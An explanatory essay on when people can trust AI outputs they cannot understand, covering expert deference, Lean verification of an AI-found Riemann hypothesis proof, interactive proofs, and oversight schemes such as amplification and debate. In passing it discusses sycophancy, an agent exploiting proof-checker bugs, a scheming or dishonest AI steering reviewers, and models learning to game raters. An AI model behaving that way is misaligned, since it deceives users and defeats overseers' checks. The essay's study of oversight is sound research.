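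In practice, relying on tests of an AI system means relying on the competence and honesty of whoever chose the tests, ran them and reported the results. Koskinen objects that Durán and Formanek never discuss who is responsible for this work. Ortmann fills that gap, at least where evaluators exist, by requiring them to be trustworthy. If Ortmann's requirement is added to Durán and Formanek's account, someone must understand the tests even if no one understands the computation.

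That person also has to know the subject, as a later example from Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) shows. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they shuffled the labels and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán says the score still doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

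A reliabilist cannot reject the network's output just because the idea is offensive or the mechanism is unknown. If the network were right about most strangers, its output would be evidence. Durán makes the better argument that its accuracy score does not show that it is, because developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and the result might not hold for a larger and more varied population. But someone who knew nothing about how police and courts produce the label "criminal" would have had little reason to doubt the score, which is the same problem as Goldman's diploma in astrology.

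A single figure for reliability can also hide differences that matter to the person relying on it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that whether a doctor or an AI system is more reliable can depend on the level of detail at which they are compared. A tool might do better than the doctor overall but worse with children. *The epistemic cost of opacity* goes further and denies that a doctor who relies on a reliable but opaque system gains knowledge, because from the doctor's point of view the belief could easily have been false, so the doctor is lucky to be right. A doctor who only has to choose a treatment might not care whether the belief counts as knowledge, but would care about being unable to tell which patients the tool gets wrong.

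### Whether someone must still understand

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make a different argument about Koskinen's missing person. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, so their case does not depend on the faults of current systems. They argue that depending on a human expert is acceptable because someone in the community still has the understanding, and others can question, contest and hold that person to account. If no human understands an AI's output, the community has no such person. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, as Ortmann claims, but think science also aims at understanding.

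Heidari and Mohseni require that the community's members can together explain its claims, challenge them, and pass on the skills to do so, but no individual has to understand everything. When physicists stopped deriving the results their instruments relied on, specialists and toolmakers kept that knowledge. In the first computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, a program checked more cases than any human could, but people had designed the strategy and understood the program. By contrast, an AI can now take over a task, including the checking, without any human keeping the understanding that people needed to do it.

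Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would likewise let people use an AI's finding before anyone can explain it, once someone has verified it, provided that scientists label it as not yet understood and give priority to explaining the findings whose failure would do the most harm. They therefore agree with Ortmann on the narrow question of whether to rely on a well-tested result today.

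The disagreement is about what happens later, when a system that was accurate in its tests may fail in a new domain and a community that has lost its understanding may be unable to notice or repair the failure. Heidari and Mohseni also value understanding for its own sake and as a condition of self-government, but this practical reason bears most directly on oversight. They acknowledge that this reason would matter less if people could confirm the reliability and aims of AI systems without relying on the systems themselves.

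### Expert or instrument

Participants in this dispute often treat an AI system as something like either a microscope or a colleague. Eloïse Boisseau argued in a 2026 paper that the popular analogy between AI and human experts fails. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, a talk at the Collège de France, Boisseau objected to people who present these systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) likewise denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise and that their accuracy obliges humans to rely on them.

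Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the analogy. People draw it to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, which they can do without claiming that AI is an expert. They add that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" may overlap, and that AI is an interesting new case because it may belong to both. Chatbots do seem to fit both categories. A hospital can calibrate one against known cases, as it would a thermometer, and a doctor can then ask it why it ruled out meningitis, although its ability to answer does not show that the answer is worth having.

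Most philosophers think that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes treating these systems as if they were human testifiers when this helps to answer a question, in the way scientists reason from models. This approach does not require settling what AI is, only checking whether the similarities that matter to the question are real. Whether a person should defer to an AI then depends on whether it shares the particular features that make deference to humans reasonable.

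### One reason among others

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, because they are much better placed than their users to get certain questions right. He asks whether their outputs should replace a user's own reasons, as Zagzebski recommends for human authorities. The argument from error rates looks even stronger for AI, since some systems are more accurate than any human in a narrow field and do not get tired.

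Lange nevertheless rejects this view. Users who know a system has an excellent record may assume it has already taken account of what they know, even when it never had that information. They may also find its failures harder to spot, because it does not hesitate or show doubt as a human might. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an AI's unexplained output is left with no reasons, whereas a human colleague could usually have given her some. Lange concludes that an AI's output should count as one reason among others, even if it is a weighty one.

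His rule can be illustrated with the AI tool that looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of four situations:

| Lange's condition | An example with the scanning tool |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | The patient is a child, and the hospital tested the tool only on adults |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The tool has raised many false alarms since the hospital replaced its scanner |
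| A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees | An equally accurate colleague sees no bleed |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The radiologist knows that the patient had brain surgery last week |

Otherwise the radiologist defers. In ordinary cases, Lange's rule gives the same result as replacing one's own reasons, but it also requires staying alert for exceptions. He thinks this alertness would slow the loss of human expertise and gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on morality. But it requires a lot from the overseer. The radiologist can use the fourth condition only because she knows what information the tool received. It is much harder to guess what a general-purpose chatbot has or hasn't considered, or to say where its validated domain ends.

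### The five kinds of evidence when the expert is an AI

All five kinds of evidence that Goldman says a novice can use to judge experts also exist for AI systems, but most of them are either stronger or weaker evidence than they are for human experts.

**Arguments** are weaker evidence of expertise when they come from an AI. A person who can answer every objection has usually spent years on the subject, which is why Goldman thought that skill in debate was some sign of knowledge. A language model can answer almost any objection fluently whether its original claim was right or wrong, so its fluency is little evidence that the claim was right. Displaying its reasoning steps may make matters worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that these displays encourage people to see the system as human-like and intellectually superior, and so to defer to it. But a novice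 can ask an AI many questions and request simpler versions of every answer, which few human experts have time for. This helps when the answers contain something the novice can check.

**Agreement** among copies of one AI model adds very little reason to trust their answer. The copies have the same weights, so they resemble the guru's disciples more than they resemble independent experts. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so copies can give different answers, and asking several can reveal careless slips. Suppose a model gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, 15% because of a flaw that every copy shares and 5% through random slips. A majority vote among a thousand copies will remove nearly all the slips and raise accuracy from 80% to about 85%, but more copies cannot raise it above 85%. In the earlier example, agreement between two independent experts justified more than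 85% confidence.

This matters to the organisations in Kerner's report that let AI agents review code the same agents had written. A copy that examines the reasons for a change may catch a slip, but it will tend to miss whatever the original was bound to miss. Models from different companies should be more independent, though they may share mistakes if they learned from much the same text. Heidari and Mohseni raise a related concern that the range of scientific questions could narrow if every researcher asks the same system what to study. They also note that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

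**Credentials** are weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a person, because examinations are designed for humans. A medical examination tests only a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, but it works because a person who can answer those questions can usually do many related things that the examination did not cover. AI systems' abilities do not cluster in the same way, as the very uneven success rates of OpenAI's coding agents suggest. Even if an AI passes the examination, the hospital still has to test it on the job it will do. Experts can also rate an AI directly, as they rate one another, but their ratings are informative only about work they can judge.

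**Bias** takes a different form in AI systems. Lange notes that they work without the social and economic pressures that give human experts conflicts of interest. But some of those pressures also keep experts honest. A scientist who fakes a result can lose their career. Heidari and Mohseni observe that AI systems have no reputation at stake in their claims and cannot be sanctioned as members of a profession. Their developers can lose customers or face lawsuits, but a developer's reputation depends on millions of answers, so it gives little assurance about any one of them.

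Training can also introduce a bias that human experts have in a milder form. The human raters whose scores guide the training can prefer an answer because it is agreeable. Bell lists the resulting tendency to flatter and agree with users, known as sycophancy, among the things that affect whether people are justified in relying on these systems. A sycophantic AI is like a consultant whose fee depends on the client's satisfaction, except that every copy of the AI has the same bias. If it agrees with whatever the user believes, its agreement, like the disciples', is no evidence that the belief is true. Users can partly protect themselves by asking for an answer before revealing their own view, or by presenting the opposite view in a separate conversation and seeing whether the AI agrees with that too.

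**Track records** are AI's clearest advantage over human experts. A surgeon may perform an unusual operation only twice in a career, but a developer can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers and sort the results by topic. Agreement between copies of a model is uninformative because their weights are identical, but for the same reason one copy's record applies to all the others, which isn't true of doctors trained at the same medical school.

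However, the record applies only to the version that produced it. Developers revise their models often, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls one of the resulting problems "update opacity". A doctor who has learned over months when to rely on a tool may not know how much of that knowledge still applies after an update. A useful record also requires someone who can check the answers. The assessors of AlphaFold2 could compare its predictions with measured protein structures, but a manager who asks an AI whether a ten-year research plan is wise has nothing similar to check the answer against, and may not for ten years.

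## Can a claim be checked by someone who does not understand it?

Unlike the manager with the ten-year plan, mathematicians can sometimes find out within a day whether an AI's answer is right. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. But the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who build and use the software for checking such proofs, published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

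Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the pattern of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to the expected number. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

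Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of code in the proof language Lean, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and he decided not to release it. He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

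### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those a journal proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, so a machine can check all of it against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The software for this is called a proof assistant, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). People used to write formal proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

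The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks whether a proof is valid by applying a fixed set of logical rules to each step. If a step concludes B from "A" and "A implies B", the kernel checks that the proof has already established both premises. It has no information about why the step is a good idea, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the step. A mathematician can therefore distrust Claude completely and still accept Claude's proof, as long as the kernel doesn't accept invalid proofs.

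Every proof also has to start from some axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. This leaves room for cheating, because someone could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The mathematician Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore had Lean list every axiom on which the final theorem depends. There were three, all standard in Lean:

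- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- **Choice:** one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- **Quotient soundness:** when one sorts things into groups by some relation, things that stand in that relation end up in the same group.

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs that could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for many years people found very few such bugs in Lean. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them, and discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly. Some users began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug when a valid proof was too hard to find. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked to.

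The usual protection is to run several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. A second kernel's approval adds little if that kernel would make the same mistakes as the first, as with Goldman's second experts. For example, lean4lean follows the design of Lean's official kernel very closely, so it may share mistakes in that design, whereas nanoda is a separate program written in Rust.

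Breitner wanted a kernel that came with a proof of its own soundness, so under his supervision Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator de Moura, the proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run, could still have a bug. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

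Durán and Formanek could not say where the chain of checks on checks ends, but here we can follow it quite far. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. The soundness proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do. The remaining risk is a fault in a compiler or computer, which people reduce by using several of each.

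Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran Sutherland's checks for him. This could be a problem, because copies of one model can share a blind spot, and a scheming model could in principle favour its own work. But a reader who ignores con-leche and con-ron still has the results from Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, which are all older than either. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people also compiled the archive themselves and got the same exported proof.

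Nanoda took 28 minutes to accept the whole proof, and con-leche took a little over three. On 22 November, Maier reported that no check had rejected the proof, though a few slower runs that repeated earlier checks were still going. Some older versions of the checkers could not process it because they did not support one of its constructions. Maier also quoted Sutherland, who had told Scientific American that the risk of something suspicious was "approximately zero".

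### The part that people had to read

The kernels established that the proof proves something. Whether that something is the Riemann hypothesis was a question for people. Written out in words, the formal statement that they had to read is:

*For every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

The natural numbers in Lean start from 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes the one point where the zeta function has no finite value. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement, and the definition of the zeta function it uses, long before anyone had a proof. Both are in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics with more than 700 contributors.

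It is easy to get such a statement wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean published eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Fermat's Last Theorem can plausibly be written in two lines as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean compiles this without an error, but it is false because a, b and c can all be 0.

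A mistake that makes the formal statement false would do little harm, since no kernel would accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to values of n that are both at least 3 and below 3, there would be no such values, and every kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof.

A library of 17 million lines could also redefine a familiar term somewhere, so that "zeta function" meant something simpler in the final theorem. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement, without a proof, in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

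The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and was already in Mathlib. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

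People can also assume that a successful check shows more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. According to Xena, in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). In such a case the theorem can be true while the written argument is wrong.

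### Whether an unread proof is a proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should not call Alpöge's code a proof, because a proof has to be something people can understand and share. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could then use those ideas elsewhere.

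De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a proof gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's testimony, because the reader can in principle go through it alone. They concede that mathematicians often trust one another about fields they don't know, and that published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. Still, they think a proof must be intelligible and shareable to justify belief.

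The obvious reply is that truth and insight are separate goods and that mathematicians can have one before the other. Hales, for instance, says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. The thousands of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an assumption, whether or not anyone can explain why the hypothesis holds. The mathematician Terence Tao also separates the two goods. In a lecture quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), he asked his colleagues to give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

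People can check a Lean proof for themselves too, so the argument about testimony is weaker than it looks. Anyone who has a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the exported file instead of taking the word of Alpöge, Claude or Sutherland. They would still be relying on a program that somebody else wrote, but a person who spent years reading 250,000 pages would be relying on their own memory and concentration, which are surely less reliable than several kernels.

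An intelligible proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, people using AI models had reported problems. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Vakil posted the draft a year earlier than planned, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished paper. But it met De Toffoli and Duede's two conditions without justifying belief in the hypothesis.

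Heidari and Mohseni are more convincing about what is missing, which is an explanation. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." People began working on that straight away, knowing that the proof was correct. By 30 November, a group at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof by a factor of about 58, to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo had directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, and another mathematician had produced a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that in October human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians seem to be doing roughly what Heidari and Mohseni advise, which is to use a verified finding first and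 give priority to explaining it.

It matters little for oversight whether the word "proof" fits. An overseer deciding whether to rely on a theorem needs to know that it is true, and the kernels can verify that.

### Checking by asking questions

Lean can check Claude's work because Claude wrote out every step in a formal language. Most answers people want from AI are not written that way. But a person can still ask the AI questions about its answer, and computer scientists have studied when this can establish that a claim is true. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier of a claim. The prover may be dishonest, and the verifier could not have worked out the answer alone.

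In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell, but if they don't, the friend can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so ten correct answers give the man good evidence of a difference he cannot see.

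A checking procedure is sound if it rarely accepts false claims and complete if it rarely rejects true ones. It needs both properties to be useful, because it could be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim or perfectly complete by accepting every claim. The man's test is perfectly complete, since a truthful friend always passes, and the man can make it as sound as he likes by repeating it.

Rusins Freivalds found a test of this kind for matrix multiplication in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose an AI is given matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, claiming that AB = C. The verifier picks a random list t of zeros and ones, one for each column of C, then computes Bt, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with Ct. If C is right, the two always agree.

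Take a small case in which the AI has got one entry wrong:

A = [1 2; 3 4]  B = [5 6; 7 8]  true product = [19 22; 43 50]  AI's answer C = [19 22; 43 **51**]

| Random list t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |

Two of the four possible lists expose the error. For matrices of any size, at least half of the possible lists expose a wrong answer. If C is wrong somewhere in column k, then changing only the k-th number in any list t, from 0 to 1 or the reverse, changes the gap between A(Bt) and Ct. The gap therefore cannot be zero for both lists, so at least one list in each such pair exposes the error, and each round misses it at most half the time. The chance that five rounds with fresh lists all miss it is at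 most 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while five rounds of Freivalds' check take at most 15 million. The verifier has to know what a matrix product is, but doesn't need to know how the AI found its answer, C. The AI must choose C before it can see the random lists, because otherwise it could pick a wrong answer that passes the check for all of them.

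### When the checker is a person

The theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier is an algorithm that never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption and put a human with limited time in the verifier's place. The prover is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. The human asks for details, checks them, rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Three numbers describe each round:

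- **q** is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the human carries it out correctly. For Freivalds' check it is 1/2.
- **c** is the lowest chance that the human does carry it out correctly.
- **a** is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer to the question.

A false claim can get through either because the check misses the error or because the human slips. Its chance of passing a round is therefore at most

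q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The human keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. A human willing to accept a false claim with probability δ accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, so a 5% risk requires a score of 20. With Freivalds' check and a human who slips 1% of the time, q̄ is 0.505, so each pass nearly doubles the score, and it exceeds 20 on the fifth pass.

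Their first theorem, on soundness, is that the human will accept a false claim with probability at most δ. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with £1 and can only make bets that are fair or worse. However they choose their bets, they have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. When a claim is false, the score behaves like the gambler's money, because it grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero. The theorem holds even if the AI is dishonest and adapts its answers to everything the human has asked.

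The second theorem, on completeness, is that the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed. In the example, if an honest AI also answers adequately 99% of the time, the product over five rounds is about 90%. Each extra round makes a false claim less likely to survive, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. This theorem does require the AI to cooperate, since a dishonest AI can get a true claim rejected by answering badly.

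Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that an AI draws up and claims has no conflicts. Each requirement is easy to check. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, anyone who compares the two entries will see the conflict. The organiser first makes a complete list of requirements, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the original records.

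Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. A random check misses the violation 95% of the time, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. Now suppose the organiser errs on 1% of checks, and each error makes a satisfied requirement look violated. The organiser would then reject about 45% of schedules that satisfy every requirement, since the chance of such a schedule passing all 59 checks is only 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.55.

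The number of rounds depends on how likely a single check is to expose a false claim:

| A false claim | Chance that one check exposes it | Checks needed to miss it less than 5% of the time | Chance that a true claim survives them if the reviewer errs on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation among 100 requirements | 1% | 299 | 5% |
| One violation among 20 | 5% | 59 | 55% |
| Five violations among 20 | 25% | 11 | 90% |
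| A wrong matrix product, with Freivalds' check | At least 50% | 5 | 95% |

Freivalds' check works well because a single wrong entry anywhere in the matrix makes at least half of all possible tests fail, whereas the organiser finds a single conflict in a schedule only by happening to check the requirement it violates.

With a list this short, the organiser should check every requirement once instead of choosing some at random. Zhang and colleagues point out that a full check settles the matter if nobody makes a mistake. It also works better than random checking if the organiser errs on 1% of checks, since a bad schedule is then accepted less than 1% of the time and a good one about 82% of the time. If the organiser checked each apparent violation again before rejecting the schedule, and errors in the two checks were independent, a good schedule would be accepted more than 99% of the time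 and a bad one still only about 2% of the time. Random checks are useful when there is too much to check in full and any falsehood would show up in many places.

Splitting a review into small checks can also help because people do small checks more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a product of matrices with 20 rows and columns, with the same total human effort for each. Under their assumptions, direct multiplication goes wrong about 6.2% of the time, exceeding a 5% limit on false acceptance. Five rounds of Freivalds' check accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. But if direct multiplication were only half as mentally demanding as they assumed, it would also meet the limit. They chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured how reliably people do such checks.

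Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI questioned another with no prescribed checks and no score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept the answers. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without a revision, and only 15% of the wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions, accepting 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. A human who questions an AI about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position, which is one reason some researchers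 want a second AI to argue the other side.

### What the checker must still have

People can check some claims without understanding the argument for them, but they need a precise claim that they do understand. The organiser knows what a conflict is, and number theorists could read the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and see that it was the right one. An engineer who has to approve an AI's change to a program often lacks such a claim. "This change fixes the login fault and breaks nothing else" is clear enough in conversation, but no one has a complete list of what "nothing else" covers. Engineers can sometimes replace such a claim with a formal one and prove it, as Breitner did when he proved that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Someone then has to judge whether the formal claim captures what the program's users need, because a kernel cannot check that.

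The check must also have a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI behaves, which Haiku's questions did not have. To get that known chance, the organiser writes the list of requirements before the AI can influence it, then chooses from the list at random. Follow-up questions about suspicious entries are still worth asking, but they should earn no extra credit in the score, because an AI hiding a conflict could steer the conversation away from it. Zhang and colleagues let the organiser mix random and follow-up questions, but this makes the review longer. If only one question in five is random, and the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, a schedule with 100 requirements needs 1,663 passed checks to reach the 5% standard.

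Finally, people need good reason to trust the checker, whether it is a program or a person. Lean's kernels are small enough for experts to study, and several kernels can check the same proof. A human checker is harder to vouch for, because c, the second number in Zhang and colleagues' formula, has to hold for every answer the AI might give. A reviewer who makes mistakes on 1% of ordinary records may make many more when an AI presents accurate records in a confusing way. An average error rate from earlier reviews would not reveal this, especially if the AI in those reviews was trying to help.

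## What do proposals for overseeing stronger AI assume that humans understand?

The conference organiser could check a schedule because its requirements fitted on a list. Nobody could write such a list for a city's transit system, and a person who cannot design a good system may not recognise one until passengers have used it for years. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". They also cause trouble in training, because if the people who score a model's answers cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, the model will learn to produce work that looks good.

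The main proposals for scalable oversight are meant to get reliable scores from people when a judgement is too hard for them to make directly. Most break that judgement into smaller ones that a person can make.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

In iterated amplification, the method that Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person trains a model with the help of copies of the same model. Suppose the question is what could go wrong with a hundred-page engineering design, which is too long for the person to absorb. Training then repeats these steps:

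1. The person thinks of a smaller question that would help, such as whether the cooling system has a backup.
2. A copy of the model answers it, and the person asks several more questions in the same way.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the result, so that it learns to answer the original question directly.

The model's first answers are random, so the person can initially answer only questions that need no help from it. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions, because the model can answer the simple parts, and the model learns to copy these answers too. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it takes over most of that work.

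The person has to understand which small questions bear on the large one and what follows from their answers, but takes the answers on trust. This is risky because errors accumulate. Suppose a question depends on five smaller ones, each of which depends on five more, and the final answer is right only if all 25 of the smallest questions are answered correctly. If each of those answers is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 60% of the time.

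Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program split the questions, and the researchers acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real questions. The finished model may also find a shortcut instead of solving a problem the way a person divided it, so it can be as opaque as any other neural network.

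In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose a method in which users judge results instead of producing them. A user rates a system's behaviour, a second model called the reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the system trains to earn high predicted ratings. In recursive reward modelling, systems that the user has already trained help rate results that are too hard for the user to rate alone.

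For the transit system, a user might first train one helper to forecast passenger numbers and another to estimate building costs, since people can check both against real figures. The user would then rate whole transit plans using the helpers' reports. The user has to know what a good transit system is for and how passenger numbers and costs relate to that purpose, but trusts the helpers' figures for lines that nobody has built.

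Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They note that the second assumption can fail for a yes-or-no question, but think it holds again if the user also demands an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to write. This was easier to assume in 2018, before language models could defend wrong answers so fluently. The user needs a way to find the weak point in an explanation, and debate is meant to provide one.

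### A debate about a piece of code

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the system the judge picks.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work when an AI system (the coder) has written a code change too large for the judge to review. A second system (the reviewer) claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, where the function calls a library (ready-made code that other people wrote), and claims that the library does not do what the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation.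 The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one on the company's production machines. The judge can then look up which version those machines run.

The judge has to understand what a version number is and why the dispute now depends on it, but never has to read the code. Looking up the version settles only this dispute. Even if the coder is right about the library, the change could still have many other faults. The judge infers that it doesn't by assuming that the reviewer was trying to win, was able to find faults, and would have raised a better objection if there had been one. This inference requires the judge to trust the contest between the two systems, even if the judge completely distrusts the coder.

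Irving and his co-authors proved that in principle, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step of a computation. The other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, Alice's result for it, and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits (zeros or ones), 20 of which give the location of the step.

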